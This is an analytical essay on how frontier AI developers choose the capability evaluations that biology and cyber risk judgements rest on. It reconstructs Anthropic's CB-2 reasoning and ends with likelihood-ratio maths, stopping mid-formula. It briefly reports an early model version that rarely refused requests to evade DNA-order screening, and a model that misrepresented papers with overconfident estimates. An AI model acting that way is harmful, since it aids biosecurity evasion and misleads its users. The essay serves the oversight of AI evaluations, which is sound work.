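# Load-bearing evaluations: choosing the tests that an AI deployment risk judgement rests on, and the minimum quality they need

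## Capability evaluations and the risk judgements they support

Before an AI company releases a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what current systems can do, its staff test whether the model could help someone cause a disaster. They ask it virology questions, have it try to break into practice computer systems, and have specialists probe it. These tests are called capability evaluations. The company must use the dozens of scores they produce to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Its conclusion from the tests about how dangerous the model is, and why, is called a risk judgement.

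OpenAI made such a decision in November 2026 about two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's determination that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. Only Astra meets "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI released the models with more monitoring than before, and planned to give only a small group of separately approved users the version of Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

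### From threat model to decision

The work starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what route, and what the AI would have to contribute. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the UK government's AI Security Institute before it took its present name in February 2025, explains that the institute's staff cannot translate test results into a risk assessment without detailed models of the paths to harm. Companies usually write their threat models with outside specialists, and at OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group must approve them. Three threat models recur across the company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

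The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold in advance. This is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. Thresholds are usually defined in words rather than scores. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns stronger actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and novel weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19. OpenAI also has two levels, and requires safeguards against misuse before deployment for a model at High and as early as development for a model at Critical.

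No test measures "significantly help" directly, so someone has to choose which results count as a warning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, gives an example. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests and their results.) More than a dozen specialists graded the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Anthropic treated a median grade of 2 as a meaningful signal of CB-1 ability. The signal for CB-2 was a grade of 4 from at least a third of the specialists, and from no fewer than three. The median grade was 2. Two biologists gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4.

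*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, describes three common ways to argue from a test score to a risk judgement. In a relative assessment, the developer argues that the new model is weaker than one it has already judged safe, or about as strong as one whose safeguards it will reuse. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a step that holds attackers back, such as laboratory skill among novices, and the developer tries to show that the model does not remove it. In a threat simulation, people carry out a harmless stand-in for a long stretch of the attack, with and without the model. Developers tend to move to a more demanding argument when a less demanding one no longer works, though they often mix them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, relies partly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. The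 new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that earlier model.

Developers differ in who makes the risk judgement. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frontier developers separate the testing team from the team that builds the model, and some also separate the testers from the decision-makers, so that project pressure does not fall directly on the testers. At Anthropic, subject-matter experts write up their findings and take comments from colleagues, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two required safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it is released to the public. The Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations, and a committee of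 the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

The release decision need not follow from the thresholds. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, but applied the matching safeguards anyway, which were classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in real time and controls on who may have an exemption. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, not because of either CB finding, and stated explicitly that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. A reader of only the chapter on policy thresholds would have missed the evidence that settled the decision.

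### Four kinds of evaluation

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually graded by software. One benchmark in the Mythos Preview assessment covers virology and includes images. The model scored 0.574 on it, while human experts averaged 0.221. The experts' average is the baseline, a comparison group's score that testers use to interpret a result. The gap is less alarming given that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already scored 0.483. The AI Security Institute warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because answering questions is not how people would use a model to do harm.

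In an agentic task, the model uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps. The usual agentic task in cybersecurity is "capture the flag", where the model must find a string of text hidden in a target computer system. For biology, Anthropic used a task from the company Dyno Therapeutics in which the model had to predict and design the function of genetic sequences from a small set of measurements. Each model had eight attempts, with two hours of tool use and a million tokens of text per attempt. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people at the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos Preview's average score was higher than three quarters of their scores but lower than the best.

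Expert red teaming is open-ended probing by specialists, who then judge how much the model could help an attacker. The grades from 0 to 4 described above came from such an exercise. The specialists used a helpful-only version of the model, which lacks the trained refusals, so that nobody would mistake a refusal for inability. Red teaming can reveal things that no benchmark was designed to test. For example, the specialists noticed that Mythos Preview preferred over-engineered plans to simple ones and seldom challenged a user's mistaken premise. However, red teaming has limited coverage, and the AI Security Institute notes that its testers usually try each scenario only once.

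An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists with no weapons background to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Each had 16 hours. Six had only the internet, ten had Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have called a result below 1.8 notable. The trial took up to 448 hours of skilled work from these three groups alone, before any grading.

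The times below follow the tiers into which the AI Security Institute sorts its own tests.

| Kind | What it uses up | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Computing time; questions and grading rules written by experts | A few days to run, one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Agentic task | Computing time, tools, a safe test environment, often a human baseline | A few days, or one to two weeks if staff tune prompts and tools by hand |
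| Expert red teaming | Many hours of scarce specialists | One to two weeks for a limited round, several weeks for a full one |
| Uplift trial | Participants, a control group and expert graders | Several weeks |

The Frontier Model Forum gives similar figures. Comparisons that rely mostly on automated benchmarks take days, and a bottleneck assessment of a model close to a threshold takes up to a couple of weeks. The Forum calls uplift studies extremely resource intensive and doubts that developers can run one for every model. Elicitation (prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget) adds time to all four kinds, because a careless attempt shows less than the model can do.

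### What makes an evaluation load-bearing

An evaluation is load-bearing if a different result would have changed the risk judgement or the deployment decision. In the biology tests of Mythos Preview, the red teaming was load-bearing for the CB-2 judgement. If a third of the specialists had given the model a 4, Anthropic's own marker would have pointed to CB-2, and the company could hardly have kept its conclusion without a long explanation. The exact score on the virology questions was not load-bearing, because the model would still have scored twice the expert average with 0.45 instead of 0.574.

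OpenAI first thought that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, might reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, reports that more evidence and further evaluations persuaded the company that the model does meet the threshold and that stronger safeguards must follow. Those further evaluations were load-bearing as a group because they helped change the company's risk judgement.

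Many other tests serve different purposes, and some are used only for tracking. Anthropic still reports a set of AI research tasks on which Mythos Preview beat the best human performance, but only to compare the model with earlier ones. The same tasks once served as a rule-out, a result strong enough to conclude that a capability is absent (a rule-in shows that it is present). They have since become saturated, which means that models score too high for the tasks to separate safe from dangerous levels of ability. A test that is load-bearing for one model can therefore be useful only for tracking by the next.

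Screening tests identify which models need further testing. The AI Security Institute runs slower, more thorough tests when quick automated ones give a surprising result. The risk judgement then usually rests on the later tests. But the Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically let a model skip the full assessment if they expect it to stay well below the frontier on broad benchmarks. In that case the screening test is the only evidence, so it is load-bearing however little effort it took.

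Many of the remaining evaluations are there for publicity. The Mythos Preview card has a long chapter of scores in programming, mathematics and web search, which readers can use mainly to compare the model with others. Anthropic does not list any of those tests among its evaluations for chemical and biological weapons. Other evaluations are experiments in how to test models. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, identifies several that OpenAI labels exploratory. In one of them, the model has to predict the outcome of unpublished biology experiments, and the test uses only 21 results from seven academics.

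Developers have begun to separate the evaluations that a risk judgement rests on from the others they report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the evaluations "used to assess" a threshold on different pages from "additional informational assessments". That helps, but a test in the first group may still have been unable to change the conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi asks this about Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026: which results would have changed Anthropic's mind on cybersecurity, and which higher number would have triggered the second biology threshold? Without an answer, outsiders have to work out for themselves which evaluations were load-bearing.

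The effort is worthwhile because testers have so little time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, gives its timeline in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on 26 October, delivered first findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November. Its final report was due on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first received access. During that time, SecureBio found that an early version, with the outer layer of biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. An uplift trial of several weeks would barely have fitted into those 22 days. Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos Preview. It ran its red teaming and uplift trials on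 an earlier snapshot of the model and relied on automated tests to show that the released version was no more dangerous.

With so few days, a team cannot check every test with equal care, and it does not need to. Anthropic dropped one set of short computational biology tasks after finding possible faults in the task descriptions and scoring. It said the tests it dropped had played only a very limited role in earlier judgements. If so, any faults did little damage to those judgements.

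The dispute over Mythos 5.2 centred on one estimate. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. According to thezvi, the company estimated the speed-up at 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the data gave 2 or more. Anthropic judged in the system card that the model had not reached the threshold, but an estimate about 6% higher would have reached it. The day after the release, the company acknowledged in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expects from future models. In thezvi's view this was too late, since the evidence already available made a confident "no" impossible. That criticism seems fair on the numbers he quotes.

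### Safety policies, system cards and risk reports

Tying tests to decisions in this way is a recent practice. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a published safety policy in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve had published a policy, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

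The policies change, so anyone checking an old judgement needs the version in force when that judgement was made. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now puts less emphasis on whether a single test rules a capability in or out. OpenAI was rewriting its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

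A policy sets the rules in advance, and the risk judgements appear in other documents. Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report that assesses the overall risk from all its models and safeguards. Between those reports, the system card for each new model explains what that model changes, so the two documents have to be read together. In the system card for Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic states that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) remains low, and refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the reasoning.

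## Finding the evaluations a judgement rests on

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. Fewer than 20 cover the tests for chemical and biological weapons, and only some of those tests could have changed the conclusion. To find those tests, a reviewer can write the conclusion as an argument, match each evaluation to the premise it supports, and then ask whether the conclusion would still hold without that evaluation and whether the opposite result would have changed the decision.

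### Writing the conclusion as an argument

Developers often publish a conclusion, such as "the model does not cross the threshold", next to a list of results and leave out the reasoning that connects them, so the reviewer has to write it down. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this in safety cases, which divide a claim of safety into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the reviewer starts with a route to harm, then describes a task that stands in for part of that route, the conditions under which testers set the task, and the result. To write this out, the reviewer has to explain why a score on the task is evidence about the harm.

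Here is an example in which every detail and number is invented. A developer wants to release a model without extra biological safeguards, on the grounds that the model cannot get a novice through the laboratory work. The argument has three premises:

1. Novices fail at the laboratory work unless a skilled person helps them.
2. The model does not give that kind of help.
3. The tests brought out the best performance the model can give.

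The developer has four results. The model scores 35% on a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, and experts score 60%. In an uplift trial with harmless materials, 4 of 30 novices succeed with the model and 3 of 30 succeed without it. The model refuses to help in 2% of the test exchanges. It scores 94% on a general biology exam.

The troubleshooting questions and the trial both support premise 2. The refusal rate supports premise 3, because a model that often refused would do badly whatever it knew. The exam supports none of the premises, so the reviewer can put it aside. No evaluation supports premise 1, and more testing of the model would not help, because that premise comes from the threat model. The developer has to defend it with expert opinion or the record of past attempts.

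### Removing and reversing each result

In the removal check, the reviewer removes an evaluation and asks whether the conclusion still follows. In the invented example, the conclusion still follows without the troubleshooting questions, because the trial measures novices directly. It also follows without the trial, though less securely, so neither evaluation looks essential.

In the reversal check, the reviewer imagines the opposite result and asks whether the developer would have decided differently. If 15 of the 30 novices had succeeded with the model, the developer could not have defended a release without safeguards, whatever the model scored on the questions. If the model had scored 80% on the questions and the trial had come out the same, the developer could still have argued that the model's knowledge did not help novices in the lab. So the trial is load-bearing and the questions are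 not. The refusal rate is also load-bearing, although it does not measure a dangerous ability, because at a rate of 60% nobody could tell whether the poor results came from inability or refusal.

When the two checks disagree, the reversal check takes precedence because it matches the definition of a load-bearing evaluation. The removal check is still worth doing first because it is quick and exposes premises that depend on a single test. Reviewers should also try removing evaluations in groups, since two tests that support each other both look unnecessary when removed one at a time but may share a flaw. Likelihood ratios, rather than either check, measure how strongly a result should count.

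Outsiders usually have to guess what a developer would have done with a different result, and the best guide is what it did when a result changed. Anthropic gives its models two long virology tasks, in which the model works through the process of acquiring a pathogen, and regards a score above 0.80 as notable. On one of them, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 in April 2026, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 in June and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 in September. The score fell below Anthropic's line and then rose above it again, and each time the company treated the new model as having CB-1 abilities (significant help with known weapons). In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps the grading rules gave credit for. According to the card, Anthropic would have assumed CB-1 by default because of its red teaming, another human exercise and the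 model's general strength, so the virology task was not load-bearing.

A reviewer who knows which evaluations a judgement rests on doesn't have to investigate every oddity. Another of Anthropic's CB-1 tests covers DNA order screening. In June the company defined "high concern" as evading all screening methods for at least one pathogen. In September it required success on every grading criterion, for all ten pathogens and all methods, which is much harder. This change would be serious in a load-bearing test, but it matters little here because Anthropic was planning to retire the test and already assumed that the model had CB-1 abilities.

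### How the kind of argument changes the answer

The same benchmark can be decisive in one argument and irrelevant in another. The Frontier Model Forum describes three types of assessment: comparison with an earlier model, tests of a bottleneck, and simulation of the threat. The judgement rests on different evaluations in each.

When a developer judges a new model's risk by comparing it with an earlier model, the judgement depends heavily on the tests the developer ran on the earlier one. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In June, it judged Claude Sonnet 5 in a similar way against its larger models. Anyone checking such a judgement has to go back to the earlier model's system card. Comparisons can also form chains. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1, and judged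 Mythos 5.1 partly by asking whether it had overcome the weaknesses of Mythos 5. If the testers of Mythos 5 had exaggerated those weaknesses, the error could have affected the judgements of both later models.

The new tests in a comparison only have to show that the two models are close. A general benchmark may do this as well as a biological one, provided that it still separates strong models from weaker ones and that the testers use the same prompts for both models. The Forum points out two ways this can fail. Near a threshold, a small gain on a benchmark may go with a large gain in dangerous ability. A model may also acquire a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, that the old benchmarks do not measure, so it could score lower than its predecessor and still be more dangerous.

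In a bottleneck argument, the whole conclusion can rest on a single test of the step that holds attackers back, but only if the experts were right that attackers have no other way past that step. The Forum's example is ideation, the step of thinking up a new biological threat. A model that fails a test of ideation may still help with other parts of the work. An attacker might also use a second model for ideation, or wait for better tools.

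A developer that runs a simulation does not have to assume that any particular step holds attackers back, so the risk judgement rests almost entirely on that trial. A reviewer can ignore most of the question benchmarks and focus on who took part, how realistic the task was and whether the group without the model had a fair chance.

### Cheap early tests and expensive later ones

Most developers start with tests that need few resources and use the results to decide whether to run more demanding ones. According to the Forum, they may start with part of a large benchmark and run the rest only if the model seems close to an area of concern. Many also decide in advance how large a jump in scores, or how long a gap since the last full assessment, will trigger a new one. They may deliberately give more models the full assessment than necessary, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than testing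 a harmless model twice.

Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, reasoning that the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This does the reversal check in advance, and is a sensible way to save specialists' time as long as the company has good evidence that the model is behind the frontier.

A low score on an early test can end the testing, so a developer can safely use a crude early test only if the score that triggers further testing is set well below the level of real danger. Expensive tests on one model can help set that score for the next. For example, if novices using a model that scores 50% on a question set (an invented figure) do badly in a realistic trial, the developer has some reason to worry less about another model with the same score.

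### When safeguards take over

Since June 2026 Anthropic has released its strongest models in two forms. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic concedes that the underlying model may have reached CB-1, so its argument for releasing Fable depends on Fable's safeguards keeping the risk low.

Under that argument, tests of the safeguards matter most. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less load-bearing for our overall assessment of risk" once adequate protections are in place. The protections for CB-1 include the classifiers and exemption controls described earlier, a bug bounty programme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic's argument would be unchanged if Mythos 5.1 had scored half of its 0.58 on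 the virology questions with images, but it would fail if ordinary users could easily get past the classifiers.

In November 2026, Anthropic claimed that the biology safeguards in its newest release, Fable 5.2, were as robust as those in Fable 5.1 and blocked fewer harmless requests (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*). To judge the risk from ordinary users, a reviewer should now look first at the evidence for that claim, which matters more than any biology score.

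The risk judgement still rests partly on capability tests because safeguards do not stop everyone. In June, Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritizing these attempts. Classifiers do not protect against someone who has the model itself, so for this threat the argument again depends on what the model can do.

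### Anthropic's CB-2 judgement from April to September

For CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic still argues from lack of ability, and it concluded that Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all fell below the threshold. The argument is worth reconstructing in full because Anthropic called the June case "near the border" and the evidence changed from one model to the next.

The meaning of the threshold changed too. In April, CB-2 meant significant help for actors such as expert-backed teams. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave such help because they made these teams more productive. It meant greater help, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and expected to revise the wording. By June the definition required a model to take the place of the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic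 found that Mythos 5 did not do this, but that it could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success. That finding would have put Mythos 5 over the threshold on a literal reading of the April wording. Anthropic had at least disclosed its narrower reading before it tested Mythos 5.

The argument that a model falls short of CB-2 then has four premises:

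1. The shortage of world-leading specialists is the main barrier to novel weapons.
2. The model cannot take the place of such a specialist.
3. The version that people tested was about as capable as the released model.
4. Better prompts and tools would not remove the model's weaknesses.

Most of the evaluations are relevant to premise 2. The table gives their designs and results as reported in the three system cards. It excludes tests that concern only known weapons.

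| Evaluation | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming: specialists work through a scenario and grade the model's help from 0 to 4 | More than a dozen experts. Median 2; two biologists gave 3; nobody gave 4 | Chemists' grades at or near specialist level; two biologists rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist or higher | Biologists' median 2; two chemists rated it like a knowledgeable expert and a third gave 0 |
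| Biological scenario trial: participants produce a plan on paper, and experts look for flaws | Ten PhD biologists without weapons expertise, up to 16 hours each. No plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed | Five teams of three: a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user. Every plan had critical gaps | No trial result. In a red-teaming exercise, Anthropic's science fellows produced plans of marginal feasibility |
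| Chemical trial: PhD chemists work on a novel agent | Not in the card | Seven chemists with the model, three with only the internet. Moderate uplift overall | Not in the card |
| Tabletop exercise: biologists paired with AI experts plan a crop's defence against an engineered disease in 16 hours | Not in the card | Six biologists. Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | Five biologists. Two specialist teams marginally outscored three generalist teams |
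| RNA task: predict and design the function of sequences; eight attempts, compared with 57 people | Average above three quarters of the people on both parts, below the best person | Same level; one attempt beat the best human designs | Same level; one attempt beat the best human predictions |
| Virus shell task: predict which altered shells of a harmless gene-therapy virus will assemble; eight attempts in each of five conditions | Not in the card | Above Anthropic's benchmark; best median of all models in every condition | Above the benchmark; best of all models in two conditions |

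### Which evaluations decided

The two automated tasks did not support Anthropic's conclusion, which would be easier to defend without them. Anthropic calls each task a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator of a dangerous design ability. A low score would have been good evidence that a model was far from CB-2, but a high score does not establish that the model has reached it. On the RNA task, every Mythos model has beaten Anthropic's lower benchmark, the 75th-percentile human score. On the virus shell task, both models in the table beat standard protein software by reasoning alone.

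A model could still produce one adverse result on the RNA task by reaching Anthropic's higher benchmark, an average above the best of the 57 people. No Mythos model has reached it, and the limits on time and computing may be lowering the models' scores. But Anthropic has not tied a decision to that benchmark, and a reviewer cannot assume that a higher average would have changed the judgement.

It is harder to tell whether the judgement rests on the tabletop exercise. In June Anthropic called it the strongest sign of CB-2 ability from any single evaluation. The participants had to protect a crop from a fungus that resisted a new type of treatment. Three of the six biologists were specialists in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, but most of the generalist teams did better. The graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If access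 to the model lets a generalist match a world-leading specialist, premise 2 is doubtful.

Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 below the threshold. In September the order reversed, with the specialist teams slightly ahead, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. So the exercise did not decide the threshold question, but it probably did affect the release. Anthropic listed the June result first among its strongest evidence for CB-2, and because it was worried about Mythos 5's abilities, it added classifiers to Fable 5 that restrict frontier biology research. An evaluation can therefore be load-bearing for the choice of safeguards even if the threshold judgement does not rest on it.

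The September result is also less reassuring than the team ranking suggests. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the strongest generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The specialists kept a modest advantage because they noticed technical details the model had missed, such as a conflict between several resistance genes. With two or three teams on each side, either ranking could easily be due to chance.

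The judgement therefore rested on the red teaming and the scenario trials, and more on their written findings than on their grades. In June, Anthropic gave two main reasons for placing Mythos 5 below CB-2. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced an approach that reviewers found new, and it had poor strategic judgement. It carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them, and it missed how errors build up over a long programme. In September, the company found both weaknesses again in Mythos 5.1. It also found that the model sometimes misrepresented the findings of published papers, and that it gave unfounded estimates and impractical laboratory plans with too much confidence. If the reviewers had reported workable ideas that they could not have had themselves, Anthropic would have lost its main argument.

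The September conclusion also cites "uplift trials" among the sources of this evidence, but the results Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.1 come from red teaming, the tabletop exercise and automated tasks. For that model, the conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the red teaming, with some support from comments made during the tabletop exercise.

A few expert reviewers are a narrow base for this judgement. One chemist gave Mythos 5.1 the lowest possible grade, while two others rated it as highly as Mythos 5. Differences that large suggest the grade depends heavily on who does the testing and how well that person can use the model. A few other specialists might have given Anthropic a different account of the model's weaknesses. Expert red teaming is also slow, so it will be harder to rely on as models arrive faster. More reviewers would help, as would new automated tests of the weaknesses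 that Anthropic considers disqualifying.

Premise 3 is weak too. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had at least used automated tests to compare the red-teamed version with the released one. For Mythos 5, it did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final model, but expected them to be broadly similar. For Mythos 5.1, it suspected that the decisive weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only version. Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model no higher, although Anthropic saw modest gains across its tests as a whole. One would expect this if the red teamers had worked with a weaker version. Anthropic answered that similar weaknesses are easy to observe in the final model. It reduced its confidence modestly and promised to close the gap in future testing.

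Premise 4 holds for some weaknesses and fails for others. In June the red teamers complained of invented citations, and Anthropic expected better prompting and tools to reduce them. By September the model almost never invented one. The company reports that the lack of new ideas persisted after sustained effort with better prompts, so this is the model weakness that matters most to the case. But the Forum's warning about bottlenecks applies here, because a hostile team that already has an idea does not need the model to supply one.

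Outside organisations took part in much of this work. Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA task, the Frontier Design Group ran the tabletop exercise with Anthropic, and a panel from the consultancy Deloitte red-teamed Mythos 5. But the September card includes no outside organisation's own verdict on CB-2, whereas for automated AI research it reports that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's assessment. An independent reviewer with access to the red teamers' notes could check whether their comments support the list of disqualifying weaknesses, and whether Anthropic left out contrary comments. This would be especially valuable because readers cannot repeat the red teaming.

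On the published evidence, Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 is still plausible. In two successive models, its specialists found recurring mistakes that a world-leading expert would be unlikely to make. The case would be much stronger if Anthropic had tested the final version with a larger panel.

### Have developers answered the charge that they do not explain?

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argued that this kind of reconstruction was mostly impossible. His main complaint, in the essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, was that the companies reported results that often looked strong and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

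He gave examples from three companies. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It reported that its model o3 scored close to the maximum on one biology test and matched or beat human experts on three others, but it did not explain why these results left the model below OpenAI's threshold. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without a human baseline, so readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert, or stronger but still safe. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not say what they meant or which tests were load-bearing.

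Stein-Perlman also criticised the companies for weak elicitation, but his main request was easier to meet. He wanted them to report their results, explain how they interpreted those results and say what would change their minds.

Anthropic's 2026 cards meet much of that request. The April card gives a benchmark for each biological evaluation, including the share of top grades from red teamers that would signal CB-2. For the scenario trial, the benchmark was a single plan that graders considered both substantially uplifted and credibly executable, and distinguishable from the results of earlier models. In June Anthropic listed its strongest evidence for CB-2 alongside the weaknesses it considered most disqualifying. Readers can work out from that list which evaluations the judgement rested on. OpenAI now separates the evaluations it uses to assess a threshold from those it reports for information.

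Anthropic has done less to meet the request to say what would change its mind. Neither the June card nor the September card repeats the April figure for red teaming or replaces it with another. Both cards keep numerical benchmarks for the automated tasks, which no longer decide the question, but give none for the expert judgements that do. Anthropic does not state the level at which "weak open-ended ideation" would stop being weak. In June it gave less weight to impressive results because performance on well-defined tests tends to exceed performance in real work, and because getting the best from a model takes expertise. Both points are reasonable, but they would apply equally to a model that had reached CB-2, so a reader needs to know how strong a result would have to be to overcome them.

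A developer can write down in advance which findings from an expert panel it would act on, even though fixed test thresholds can become less useful as models improve. Anthropic compares its models' scores on virology questions with images to the experts' average, but the models now score more than twice that average and the company learns little from the comparison. Anthropic also acknowledged in April that its judgements increasingly depend on subjective opinion because models have outgrown many of its objective tests. A developer in this position could, for instance, commit to treating a model as CB-2 if a third of the reviewers reported a new and workable idea that they could not have supplied themselves.

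## How far one result should move the judgement

The reversal check shows whether the opposite result would have changed the decision, but not how much the actual result should count. A low score may be good evidence that a model is safe, or it may come from a test on which nearly every model scores low.

An evaluation is informative if models with a dangerous capability tend to get different results on it from models without that capability. It is uniquely informative if this difference remains among models with the same results on all the other tests. Many benchmarks are informative alone but add almost nothing to a set of similar ones.

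### Likelihood ratios

A result's likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing it if the model has the dangerous capability, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model lacks the capability. A ratio above 1 should raise the estimated probability that the model has the capability, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of 1 should leave it unchanged.

To use the ratio, the reviewer converts probabilities into odds. A 20% chance is 20 to 80, or odds of 1 to 4. The rule for updating is then:

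posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express what the reviewer believed before the result, and the posterior odds what the reviewer should believe after it.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability, and its policy requires safeguards if the chance is above 5%. It runs a test and compares the score with a cutoff it set beforehand. A model with the capability scores below the cutoff 5% of the time, while a model without it does so 80% of the time.

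If the score is low, the likelihood ratio is 5% divided by 80%, or 1/16. The odds fall from 1:4 to 1:64, a chance of about 1.5%, and the developer can release the model without the safeguards. If the score is high, the ratio is 95% divided by 20%, or 4.75. The chance rises to about 54%, so the developer needs the safeguards.

The low score is much stronger evidence than the high one, because a fifth of incapable models also score high. After a high score, the developer knows only that the model's chance of having the capability is far above 5%, but that is enough to decide on safeguards.

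### When no result would change the decision

Now suppose the testers used weak prompts, so that capable models score low 30% of the time instead of 5%. A low score then leaves an 8.6% chance that the model is capable, and a high score raises the chance to about 47%. Both are above the 5% threshold, so the developer has to apply the safeguards whatever the score. The test therefore has no value for this decision, although the developer may still want the score for tracking.

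The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning a result before choosing. Calculating it requires figures for the losses, which are invented too. Suppose that using the safeguards causes a loss of 1 unit, mostly from blocking harmless requests, and that releasing a capable model without them causes a loss of 20 units. The safeguards are then worthwhile when the chance that the model has the capability is above 5%, which is one way to justify the developer's threshold.

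Without a test, the developer applies the safeguards and pays 1 unit. With the well-prompted test, the developer sees a high score 35% of the time and applies the safeguards, at an average cost of 0.35. In another 1% of cases, a capable model scores low and is deployed without safeguards, at an average cost of 0.20. The total is 0.55, so the test saves the developer 0.45 units.

The badly prompted test does not reduce the average loss if the developer interprets it correctly. If the developer trusts a low score anyway, it releases capable models unprotected in 6% of cases, and the average loss rises to 1.5 units, 50% more than with no test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly warns that evaluation results inform clear-cut, high-stakes decisions, and that failing to identify a dangerous capability can lead to a risky decision. In this example, the test is useful only if its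 miss rate, the share of capable models that score low, is below about 17%.

A single miss rate is a simplification, because testers are more likely to miss a model that has only just become dangerous. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe this mathematically. They put dangers on a scale of severity and assume that a model fails every test for a danger beyond its ability. The testers' estimate is the highest level of danger they detect, so it can be too low but never too high. The tests also have a sensitivity, which is the rate at which they detect danger at each level. If the sensitivity is the same at every level, the chance of failing to notice that a model has crossed a threshold is

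e^(−sensitivity × distance past the threshold)

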